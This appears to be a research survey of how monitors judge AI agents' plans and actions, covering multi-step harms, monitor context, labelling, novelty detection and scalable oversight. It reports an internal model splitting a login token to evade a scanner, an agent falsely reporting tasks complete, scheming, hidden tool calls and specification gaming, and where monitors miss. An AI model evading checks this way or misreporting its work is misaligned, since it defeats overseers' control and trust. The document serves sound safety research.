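Some harms are visible only across several steps. Hossain and colleagues wrote 95 sessions in which an agent gradually does something unsafe, for example by reading private data in one turn and sending it out in a later one. A version of NEXUS that judged each turn separately missed all 95. When it also kept a record of the data exposed so far, the permissions used, the unsafe attempts and the total cost, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. The perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would do in real sessions, because the same people wrote the unsafe sessions and chose what to record. But the first result is convincing evidence that judging turns separately misses this kind of harm, since no single turn contained enough information to detect it.

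OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the model's command because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never found a complete token. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session until the user has looked at it.

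OpenAI tested this monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and reviewers rated everything that got through as low severity. OpenAI gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot compare this monitor with auto mode.

People also seem to treat plans and single actions differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of the rejected plans were presumably harmless but not what the user wanted. The high rejection rate still suggests that users read the plans.

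### How much should the monitor read?

Wu and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on this question. They built 102 coding tasks in which an ordinary command starts a tool with hidden harmful code. In one example, a command that should clear temporary files also deletes the source code. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They varied what the monitor, a rubric model, could read.

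| What the monitor read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

To observe a command's effects, the system runs it in a sealed copy of the workspace and writes a short report on which files changed, which secrets the program read and which connections it tried to make. If the monitor rejects the command, the system restores the earlier state. More dialogue made the monitor more likely to flag harmful and harmless tools alike, whereas the report helped it distinguish between them. With the report, the monitor did slightly better without the dialogue, but the difference was only seven tasks, and each task ran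 once. A weaker model given the same report blocked far fewer harmless tools but allowed slightly more harmful ones, so the report helps fully only if the monitor can interpret it.

Anthropic also found that more text can make a monitor worse. When the auto mode model read the agent's messages and the results of its tools, it did worse on the overeager actions. When it read only the agent's commands, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that the user had plainly asked for. The final design includes the user's messages and the agent's commands. But Naihin and colleagues found that the agent's previous response was the most useful part of the prompt, because the task description alone often didn't show which actions were on task.

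Running the clinic's deletion on a copy would show exactly which files disappear, perhaps including patients' names, but the trial's report wouldn't contain the retention law. The method also can't undo anything sent outside the copy, such as an email, so the system has to cut off the network during the trial.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

Anthropic compared auto mode with people in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty requests. They worked in an artificial environment, though, and had no code of their own to lose.

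An outside test of auto mode had very different results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that in this test, auto mode missed as many as 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and 36.8% of all actions never reached the classifier. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test used 128 scenarios, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Even among the actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of those it should have stopped.

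Both results can be right. Miss rates of 11% on clearly dangerous commands and 70% on vague requests fit with Anthropic's report that its own misses came from difficulty judging consent. The clinic's plan belongs with the vague requests. The outside test also used an early version of the software, which has since changed. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after the AI safety startup Apollo Research attacked it, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

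### Who decided which plans were bad?

All these figures depend on the labels of the test cases. Naihin and colleagues read 100 of AutoGPT's 1,965 outputs, found one off task and none unsafe, and then labelled all 1,965 as safe and on task. That probably mislabelled about 20 outputs, too few to matter much. The bad cases are a bigger problem, because they wrote 57 themselves and used each about ten times, so most of them must have appeared in both the training and the test cases. The recall of 98.3% is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch bad actions that a real agent might come up with.

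The 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test are real, but an employee refused each one or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes actions whose danger nobody noticed. If the clinic's manager had approved the deletion and nobody had missed the records yet, the test would not include that case.

Language models often supply the labels too. GPT-4o wrote most of the roughly 2,900 cases for *PSG-Agent*, along with their labels, and a second copy of it removed cases whose labels it judged unreasonable. GPT-4o also ran the system in the main test, so the monitor may have scored well partly because its judgments resemble those of the model that wrote the labels. Four experts checked 200 of the cases and rated 172 of the labels as high quality and none as low. That is reassuring, but each expert rated a different 50 cases, so we can't tell from their ratings how often two experts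 would agree.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 95% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.9. For *PSG-Agent*, the kappa between a panel of language models and the experts was 0.85 to 0.90 on 100 of the agent's responses. That is high, but it compares models with people on finished responses. The best evidence on agreement between people is still from Jing and colleagues, whose three experts all agreed on 93% of cases, but they were given the policy and the evidence for each case. People would surely agree less on open-ended plans with no written policy.

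Wu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by pairing each harmful tool with a safe twin, a copy without the harmful code. They therefore knew which tool destroyed a protected file without relying on anyone's opinion. This method works only for harms that researchers can plant, so it can't settle disagreements about what the manager would have wanted.

### Does the agent do what the plan says?

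A monitor that reads a plan judges a description of what the agent will do, and that description can be wrong even when the agent is honest. In one task from Wu and colleagues, a user told the agent to publish a project by running a particular tool. The agent proposed exactly that, and auto mode, running on a different company's model, allowed it. The tool published the project but also replaced a source file with a one-line comment, which neither the plan nor the user's request had mentioned.

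An agent's account of its finished work can be wrong too. In 11 of 36 steps in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the coding agent Codex CLI reported that a task was complete when the result failed more than half of the hidden tests. The agent's own tests had all passed, and it had added a requirement that the task didn't contain. A monitor that relied on the agent's report would have accepted all 11 results.

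It is less clear whether monitors should read the agent's reasoning, the text in which it works out what to do. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the classifier judges an action, because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had already approved. But the model that split the login token in the OpenAI incident had written, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught this before the model acted. This works only if agents write down such intentions, so reasoning that shows no bad intention is weak evidence that the plan is fine.

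Approving a plan is therefore of limited use unless something also checks that the agent keeps to it. The plan monitor in *PSG-Agent* partly provides this check by passing limits on to the tools. If the clinic's monitor approved a plan to delete only exact duplicates, it could have the deletion tool refuse any file without an identical copy elsewhere. The agent's description of the plan would then matter much less.

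## What happens when a plan is unlike anything the monitor was trained on?

Most of the error rates above come from test cases that resemble the monitor's training cases or the examples in its rubric. An agent that chooses its own methods will eventually propose a plan that resembles neither.

### Three kinds of novelty

A plan can cause a known harm by a new method. Suppose the clinic's monitor has learned from many examples that agents should not delete patient records, and in every example the agent used a delete command. The agent then changes the storage provider's settings so that all files expire after two years. The records will still be deleted, but nothing in the plan looks like the deletions in the monitor's training examples.

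A plan can also consist of acceptable steps that do harm only in combination. *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate computers, builds such tasks from a fact about a person, a fact about an object and something that connects them, each on a different page. For an instruction $I$ and the pages $o_1, \dots, o_n$ that the agent sees, it requires

$$\text{harm}(I) = \text{false}, \quad \text{harm}(o_i) = \text{false for every } i, \quad \text{harm}(I, o_1, \dots, o_n) = \text{true}.$$

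For example, suppose a nurse's staff file records a latex allergy, the cheapest gloves on a supplier's page are latex, and the rota assigns her to the ward that needs gloves. An agent that orders the cheapest gloves will injure her, although none of these three documents is concerning on its own.

Finally, a plan can cause a kind of harm that nobody has identified yet. Suppose the cheaper storage provider trains an image generator on the clinic's head scans, and years later somebody discovers that it can reproduce patients' faces. Nobody would have listed that harm when the agent proposed the move.

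A trained classifier can give a confident answer in all three cases. A guard model learns which features went with which label, and a new plan still has some familiar features, so it still gets a score. The model calculates one number for "unsafe" and one for "safe", with no third number to show that a plan is unlike its training data. If changes to settings were always harmless in training, it might calculate −2 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", which gives a score of 0.018. That looks like near certainty that the plan is safe, but it reflects only the harmless changes in the training data. The order for gloves and the move to an approved provider would get low scores for the same reason.

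### Leaving harms out on purpose

It is hard to measure how often this happens with commercial guard models, because their developers train them on so much safety data that researchers can rarely be sure a harm is new to them. Even if it is, the next version may have trained on it. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution". A case is out-of-distribution if it differs in kind from the training data.

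The training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. One language model took prompts from an existing dataset and wrote answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model scored how harmful the answers were. To check for leaks, a judge model searched a sample of the training data for the seven excluded failures. It found six of them in less than 3% of the guard model's training conversations, and Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to errors by the judge. The seventh, an assistant that tries to control the user, matched 7.8%, so it may be the least new of the seven.

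Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind, and the monitor's recall was then measured on each kind of failure. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The last column gives results for the guard model combined with two novelty detectors.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
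|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe answers | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming (reasoning that contains a secret harmful plan) | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Mean of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

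The paper gives averages of 38.8% and 45.7% instead of the means in the last row, because it includes the familiar failures.

The guard model did worst on the failures that most resembled an agent's work. In one conversation, a user asks for a playlist called "Gym Beats", the tool returns an error, and the assistant says it created the playlist. In another, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails the user's data to someone before answering. Every tool call in the training data succeeded and was labeled "safe", so the guard model had learned to treat tool calls as a sign of safety. It also flagged none of the 1,998 pieces of insecure code, which look nothing like the harmful advice in its training data.

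The monitor did much better on controlling answers, such as advice to lie and make a scene in a shop to return something without a receipt. These answers are easier to catch because they respond to the same kinds of questions as the training data and contain recognisably bad advice.

Combining several guard models doesn't solve the problem. Feng and colleagues trained five and used the highest score, hoping that the models would disagree about unfamiliar cases. Average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single model, because the five scores were highly correlated and the models mostly made the same mistakes.

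### Detecting that something is new

A novelty detector estimates how unusual a case is, regardless of whether it is harmful. Feng and colleagues tested two main types. The first uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. They trained a model on safe conversations only, then had it assign a probability to each successive word of a new one. (Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $n$ words, the usual formula is

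$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right).$$

If every word in a 100-word conversation has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Lowering the probability of five words to 1% raises the perplexity only to about 2.4, while lowering the probability of fifty words to 5% raises it to about 6.3. Perplexity therefore helps detect extreme flattery, which fills the whole answer with unusual words, but not the lie about the playlist, which takes up only a few words of the conversation.

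The second detector looks at activations, the numbers that a model calculates on the way to its answer. It takes them from the last layer of the guard model, at the end of the conversation. Let $x$ be the list of these numbers for a new conversation, $\mu$ their average over the safe training conversations, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

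$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x - \mu)}.$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far something is from the average, relative to the usual variation. Suppose there are only two numbers, which vary independently, the first by about 1 and the second by about 10. If both are 5 away from their averages, the distance is about 5, and nearly all of it comes from the first number, because a difference of 5 is ordinary for the second.

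Feng and colleagues add the two types of score together:

$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}.$$

$S_{\text{OOD}}$ is the novelty score, or the average of the two novelty scores after rescaling. The weight $\lambda$ is as large as possible without lowering recall on familiar failures, so choosing it uses no information about new failures. Suppose the guard model gives two conversations a score of −2 each, their Mahalanobis distances are 60 and 90, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The combined scores are 4 and 7, so a threshold of 6 would flag only the more unusual conversation.

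Using both detectors together improved recall on six of the seven new kinds of failure, most of all on jailbreaks. The Mahalanobis detector alone did best on hidden tool calls, but it caught only 8.5% of them. To find out why, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of another model, Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and the detector gave the largest relative improvements on failures far from that line, which were the tool calls and the insecure code. The guard model alone had caught almost none of these, so recall stayed very low even after a large relative improvement.

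### The cost of flagging the unfamiliar

Most unfamiliar inputs are harmless. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was rare in the training data, and counted how many each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

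All these monitors have a nominal false positive rate of 1%, because their thresholds are set using only familiar conversations. Suppose one in twenty of the clinic's harmless plans were as unfamiliar to the monitor as Swahili was in this test. The monitor with both detectors would flag 97.8% of those plans and 1% of the rest, so its actual false positive rate would be nearly 6%.

The twenty examples solved most of the problem for Swahili, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. But someone had to know that those conversations were harmless. An agent that keeps finding new methods will keep producing new kinds of false alarm, and a person has to recognise each one before anyone can add it to the training data. MOOD also has no set of harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the extra examples made those harder to detect.

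A simpler alternative is to lower the guard model's threshold. When Feng and colleagues lowered it so that the model flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its average recall, which includes familiar failures, rose from 38.8% to 44.1%. The two detectors together reached 45.7% while still flagging 1%. Lowering the threshold is probably the better choice where harmless but unfamiliar inputs are common, although they don't report how much Swahili the guard model would flag at that setting.

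### More variety or a bigger model?

Developers train real guard models on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's training set contains, and this variety might teach a model to recognise harm in general. Feng and colleagues tested this idea by adding some of the excluded failures to the training data, which often improved detection of similar failures. For example, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on lies about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

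To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity, they compared two arrangements for each kind of failure. In the first, they trained six models, each with one of the other six kinds added to its training data, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six models flagged it. In the second, they trained a single model with all six kinds added. Training on similar failures can help in both arrangements, but only the second has one model learn from all six kinds.

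| Kind left out of training | Any of six models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lies about tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls but made little difference to most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on variety alone. But the comparison is unfair to the single model, because each of the six models may flag a different 1% of safe conversations. Together they could flag up to 6%, while the single model flags 1%.

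Broader training also helps more in practice than this comparison suggests. The single models had a mean recall of 51.8% on kinds they were not trained on, compared with 31.3% for the original guard model and 39.2% for the version with both detectors. Some of that gain comes from similarities among the seven kinds, but a developer would benefit from those too. But recall on insecure code, which resembles none of the other kinds, stayed below 2%.

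Larger guard models did somewhat better. With Qwen2.5, the guard model's average recall, again including familiar failures, rose from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding both detectors to the smallest model raised its recall to 36.7%, about the same gain as making the model twenty times larger. With Gemma 2, the guard model also improved with size, but recall with both detectors fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit the largest model. The guard model's recall on insecure code was 0.0% at every size in both families.

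All these models are small by current standards. Feng and colleagues also had models give a score based on a written set of principles, as a rubric monitor does, but the best average recall using that score alone was 18.2%. They had trained those models only to follow general instructions, so this result is little evidence of how well the much stronger models that companies use as rubric monitors would do.

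### From conversations to agents

MOOD tests monitors on conversations rather than proposed plans. Even in the two of its seven sets that involve tools, the monitor reads only what the assistant has already done. Several other studies from 2026 test agent monitors directly, but none covers all three kinds of novelty.

For known harms in new settings, the results depend heavily on the monitor. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) changed only how an agent wrote its action. Most guard models for agents train on structured tool calls, which give a tool's name and a list of inputs, but coding agents often write the same call as a shell command, a line of text for the computer's command line. A program rewrote 1,220 steps as shell commands, taking them from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text an agent reads. The program also checked that it could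 recover every original call exactly, so the meaning of each action stayed the same.

On the rewritten commands, TS-Guard's false positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29%, because it newly blocked 196 of the 868 harmless steps. It also caught slightly more harmful steps, but became worse at telling harmful steps from harmless ones. Three other guard models built for agents shifted by 27 to 47 percentage points, though all three had also done badly on the original steps. The guard model from *StepGuard* and the general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger can't tell from five specialised guard models why one was stable and four were not. A forty-line parser that restores the original format removes the problem completely for these commands, but it would not work on arbitrary programs that an agent writes.

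A change of domain can harm a monitor's performance less than a change of format. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on records of agents doing mathematics, reasoning, coding and web browsing, then tested it on household robot tasks. Its $F_1$ was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a monitor also trained on robot tasks and 70.9% for the untrained model. It correctly identified the faulty step in only 38.3% of cases, compared with 52.5% for the monitor also trained on robot tasks. But Liu and colleagues had planted the same types of error in every domain, such as loops, wrong tools and failures to stop, so the monitor had already seen the types of error it was tested on. Few of these errors resembled the loss of patient records.

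Two defences also did well in new settings when their own developers tested them. *SafeMCP* (2026) reports a safety score of 77.6% in environments that its monitor had not trained on, compared with 31.2% for an agent with no defence. The defence in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) used 55 tasks with computer files and was then tested against attacks in eight other domains, including databases and online shops. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 41% and 63%, depending on the agent's model, to at most 6.8%. This defence changes which actions the agent generates, so it isn't a separate monitor, but the result suggests that lessons about harm can carry over to new tools.

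Harmful combinations of steps are harder to detect. *G-CARB* (2026) shows that a control on the rate of harmful steps can meet its target while the average harm per task exceeds the limit. In *StepGuard*'s analysis of its own monitor's misses, 17.5% involved risks that built up over several steps. Giving a monitor more of the history doesn't help by itself if it still looks for one suspicious step. According to *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), signals from individual steps don't show whether a run still matches the task the user authorised.

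An ordinary action may also be dangerous because of the state the computer is in. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested an agent on whole desktop tasks with such hazards, and it completed 62.2% of them safely and the rest unsafely. Their strongest monitor reduced unsafe completions only modestly and did not increase safe ones.

### Harms outside the training data

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of new kinds of misbehaviour. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to recognise some kinds of misbehaviour and tested it on others, including specification gaming. In specification gaming, a system exploits a loophole in how people check its work instead of doing the task. Before training, the model missed 49% of specification gaming in coding tasks. After training on code that broke safety rules, it missed none of that code but 86% of the specification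 gaming. After training on the full collection of 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of it.

Training on known harms had therefore made the monitor worse at detecting a different harm. It had probably learned to treat the absence of familiar faults as a sign of good behaviour. When trained on biased and flattering answers, the monitor instead missed few harmful cases of any type, but it flagged 64% to 93% of harmless cases, depending on the type. Yang and colleagues tested finished solutions and reasoning rather than plans, but a monitor of plans could easily learn the same shortcut.

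Some monitors recognise harms that were left out of their training. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four risk topics from a guard model's training data, and the model did about as well as before on three of them. The model was judging users' requests, though, and harmful requests on different topics may sound much alike. *StepShield* (2026) removed each category of harmful agent behaviour in turn from the examples in a language model's prompt, and the model's score fell by only 0.02 on average. But the model's original training presumably covered all these categories, so they were not new to it even when the prompt left them out.

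A monitor can also detect a new harm but put it in the wrong category. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several lists of harms and found that models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to force unsafe content into the categories that remained. This matters little if the system blocks everything unsafe, but if the category determines who reviews the plan, the clinic's privacy problem might go to the person who handles computer viruses.

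Other harms come from what an agent fails to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that existing guard models look mainly for forbidden actions, so they can overlook these omissions. If the clinic has to tell patients before it moves their records, a plan that leaves out this step may contain only harmless actions. Training a monitor on more examples of harmful actions would not teach it to notice missing steps.

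The most capable general-purpose models may judge unfamiliar plans better, since their training data probably covers far more kinds of harm than that of these small guard models. Gemini's stability in the test with rewritten commands is consistent with this. But outsiders don't know everything in that training data, so a high score on a supposedly new harm could mean either that the model can recognise unfamiliar harms or that its training data already included this one.

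## Can a monitor judge plans made by an agent that knows more than it does?

A monitor can work out some plans that are new to it, but judging a plan is harder when the agent understands the subject better than the monitor does. Suppose the clinic's agent proposes to keep every patient record but store the scans in a format of its own design, which it claims takes up a third of the space and loses nothing a doctor needs. A monitor that knows little about medical imaging can follow every step of this plan and still not know whether the claim is true.

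Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thinks this problem defeats "output evaluation", his name for one popular hope for making powerful AI safe. Someone about to launch a system far more capable than people might justify their confidence by saying that the system only produces plans, and that people have reviewed the plan and are sure it will work.

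Soares objects that people can't tell whether a sufficiently advanced plan works. He imagines a plan that arrives as an enormous string of data. Reviewers decode it and find what seems to be DNA for a protein factory, which would build a general-purpose factory at the scale of molecules. Even then, they might be unable to confirm that the plan does this and nothing else.

He also says a real plan is more like a tree than a story. An agent might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results and design the next machine. With ten experiments and three possible results for each, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ paths through the plan, and no text of reasonable length describes what the agent would do on all of them. Reviewers who approve a summary are therefore trusting the agent to choose well later.

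Soares offers this as a rough argument about plans powerful enough to end the danger from AI worldwide. But smaller plans also branch, such as one to negotiate with five storage providers and then decide. A runtime monitor helps because it can judge each choice when the agent reaches it, with the earlier results known. It still has to understand that choice, and an early step may make sense only in light of later ones.

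### Is checking easier than doing?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, is much more hopeful about reviewing plans. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field of research and development. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

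John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, thinks such examples give a biased picture because people mostly hand over work they can easily check. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop.

Christiano replied that if it isn't obvious that a program stops, the customer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth answered that this is less reassuring if somebody is trying to fool the customer, since they will put the trick in a program that looks obviously fine. He added that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers may miss some errors. If reviewers died whenever they missed an error, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano pointed out that hardly anyone would be competent to write papers under that rule either.

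Christiano and Wentworth disagree less than this suggests, since both accept that somebody who hides a flaw needs only one hiding place, while the checker has to search everywhere. Christiano hopes other AI systems will do the searching, because a person can usually confirm a flaw quickly once somebody points to it. He looked at entries from a contest for code with hidden faults and found that laypeople could recognise the faults fairly easily with this help. Wentworth doubts that this is strong evidence, because people would rarely notice the flaws that are hard to recognise. He also notes that juries are unreliable even though the lawyers on each side point out the other's mistakes.

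Someone who claims that a program is insecure can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody follows their reasoning. The clinic could test the new image format in a similar way by converting some scans, restoring them and comparing every pixel. If the pixels match, those scans have lost nothing, and the monitor can establish this without understanding the format. If they don't match, a radiologist has to judge whether a doctor needs the missing detail.

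### A proof, a chess move and a drug

Christiano's view works best for mathematical proofs. A simple program can check a formal proof, as with proof-carrying code, no matter how much more the agent knows. A proof also has no branches that depend on events, so Soares's second objection doesn't apply. People still need to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted.

A chess move is harder to judge. Anyone can check that it is legal, and a patient beginner can check a checkmate in two moves by trying every reply. But the value of most strong moves depends on more continuations than anyone could write down. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes this point and suggests that a usable plan would be to play one move, look at the board and ask again. Even experts can misjudge that one move, though. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the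 example of the Go program AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players, who later came to see it as brilliant. A monitor with those players' judgement would have rejected the move. But the players could find out whether it was good by finishing the game, and a mistake would have lost only that game.

Suppose an agent proposes a way to synthesise a new drug. A chemist can check that the reactions balance, and a laboratory can test whether the product is the intended molecule. Both checks are probably easier than inventing the synthesis, as Christiano would expect. But no single test can confirm that the product contains nothing harmful, because it would have to cover every possible impurity, including those nobody knows to look for. The plan also branches, since the chemists will change the later reactions if an early one gives a poor yield. And if the drug turns out to harm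 patients after ten years, nobody can start over as they could in a game.

How easy a plan is to check therefore depends more on what the monitor has to confirm than on the plan's subject. A monitor that needs evidence of one good result is in the situation Christiano describes, while one that has to rule out every bad result is closer to the situation Wentworth describes.

### Choosing the plan with the best score

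*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a conversation with Wentworth about a researcher who asks an AI for plans to cure cancer and checks them for anything unfriendly. Wentworth expects most plans that would work to involve gaining power in ways people wouldn't want, so the researcher would have to reject a huge number before finding a good one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects in the comments that the same argument would apply to winning at chess, where it clearly fails, so someone would need to explain why curing cancer is different.

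Even without Wentworth's claim about power, reading more plans gives a monitor more chances to make a mistake. If it misses 10% of bad plans, and its mistakes are independent, then an agent that submits ten different bad plans will get at least one approved with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Something similar happens when a monitor scores plans and picks the best. Let $V$ be the true quality of a plan and $X$ the monitor's error, so that the score is $S = V + X$. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the best score is about

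$$3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6.$$

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that score. If the standard deviations are $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$, the general rule is

$$E[V \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, S.$$

The table also covers a monitor whose errors are three times as large, as they might be when the agent knows much more.

| Number of plans | Best score, normal errors | Its true quality | Best score, errors three times as large | Its true quality |
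|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

With the smaller errors, selection still works well. The chosen plan has a true quality of 2.3, compared with 3.2 for the plan a perfect monitor would choose. With the larger errors, the winning plan's score is more than twice as high, but its true quality is less than half as high, and about one winner in seven is worse than an average plan. A very high score is therefore a poor reason to trust a plan that the monitor lacks the knowledge to judge.

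These figures depend on extreme errors being very rare. Suppose instead that exactly one of the 1,000 plans, chosen at random, contains a mistake that the monitor counts as 50 points of quality. That plan will almost always get the highest score, but its expected true quality is 0, the same as for any plan picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose a monitor approves every plan that scores at least $t$, its errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error. Then, under slightly stricter technical conditions,

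$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \geq t] = E[V].$$

So as the threshold rises, approved plans end up no better on average than unchecked plans, because nearly all of them passed by mistake. If the errors instead have light enough tails, as normal errors do, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of approved plans rises without limit as the threshold rises.

It isn't clear which case applies to monitors of plans. Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models, which score text roughly as people would. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests and ambiguous in one. They add that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice, and that future scoring systems may have heavier tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for choosing the best of $n$ answers. For a broad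 family of scores, including some heavy-tailed ones, the best score grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. This limits how inflated the winning score can become, but not what share of that score is error.

So far the errors have been accidents, but an agent might also aim its plans at the monitor.

### Letting another model argue

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) provides early evidence that imperfect help is better than none. People who answered hard questions with an unreliable chat assistant did much better than either the assistant or people working alone.

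Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which answer is right. In the clinic, one model might defend the new image format while the other looks for a scan that comes out blurred. The judge only has to look at that scan. An opponent that knew the law on patient records could also bring it up.

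Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods on 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, each defending one of two statements. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. This is a real gain, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, which could be the wrong one, accuracy didn't improve. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, although that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

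Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, but that drop could be due to chance. Groups of AI judges did no better, though a weighted vote among people reached 65.3%.

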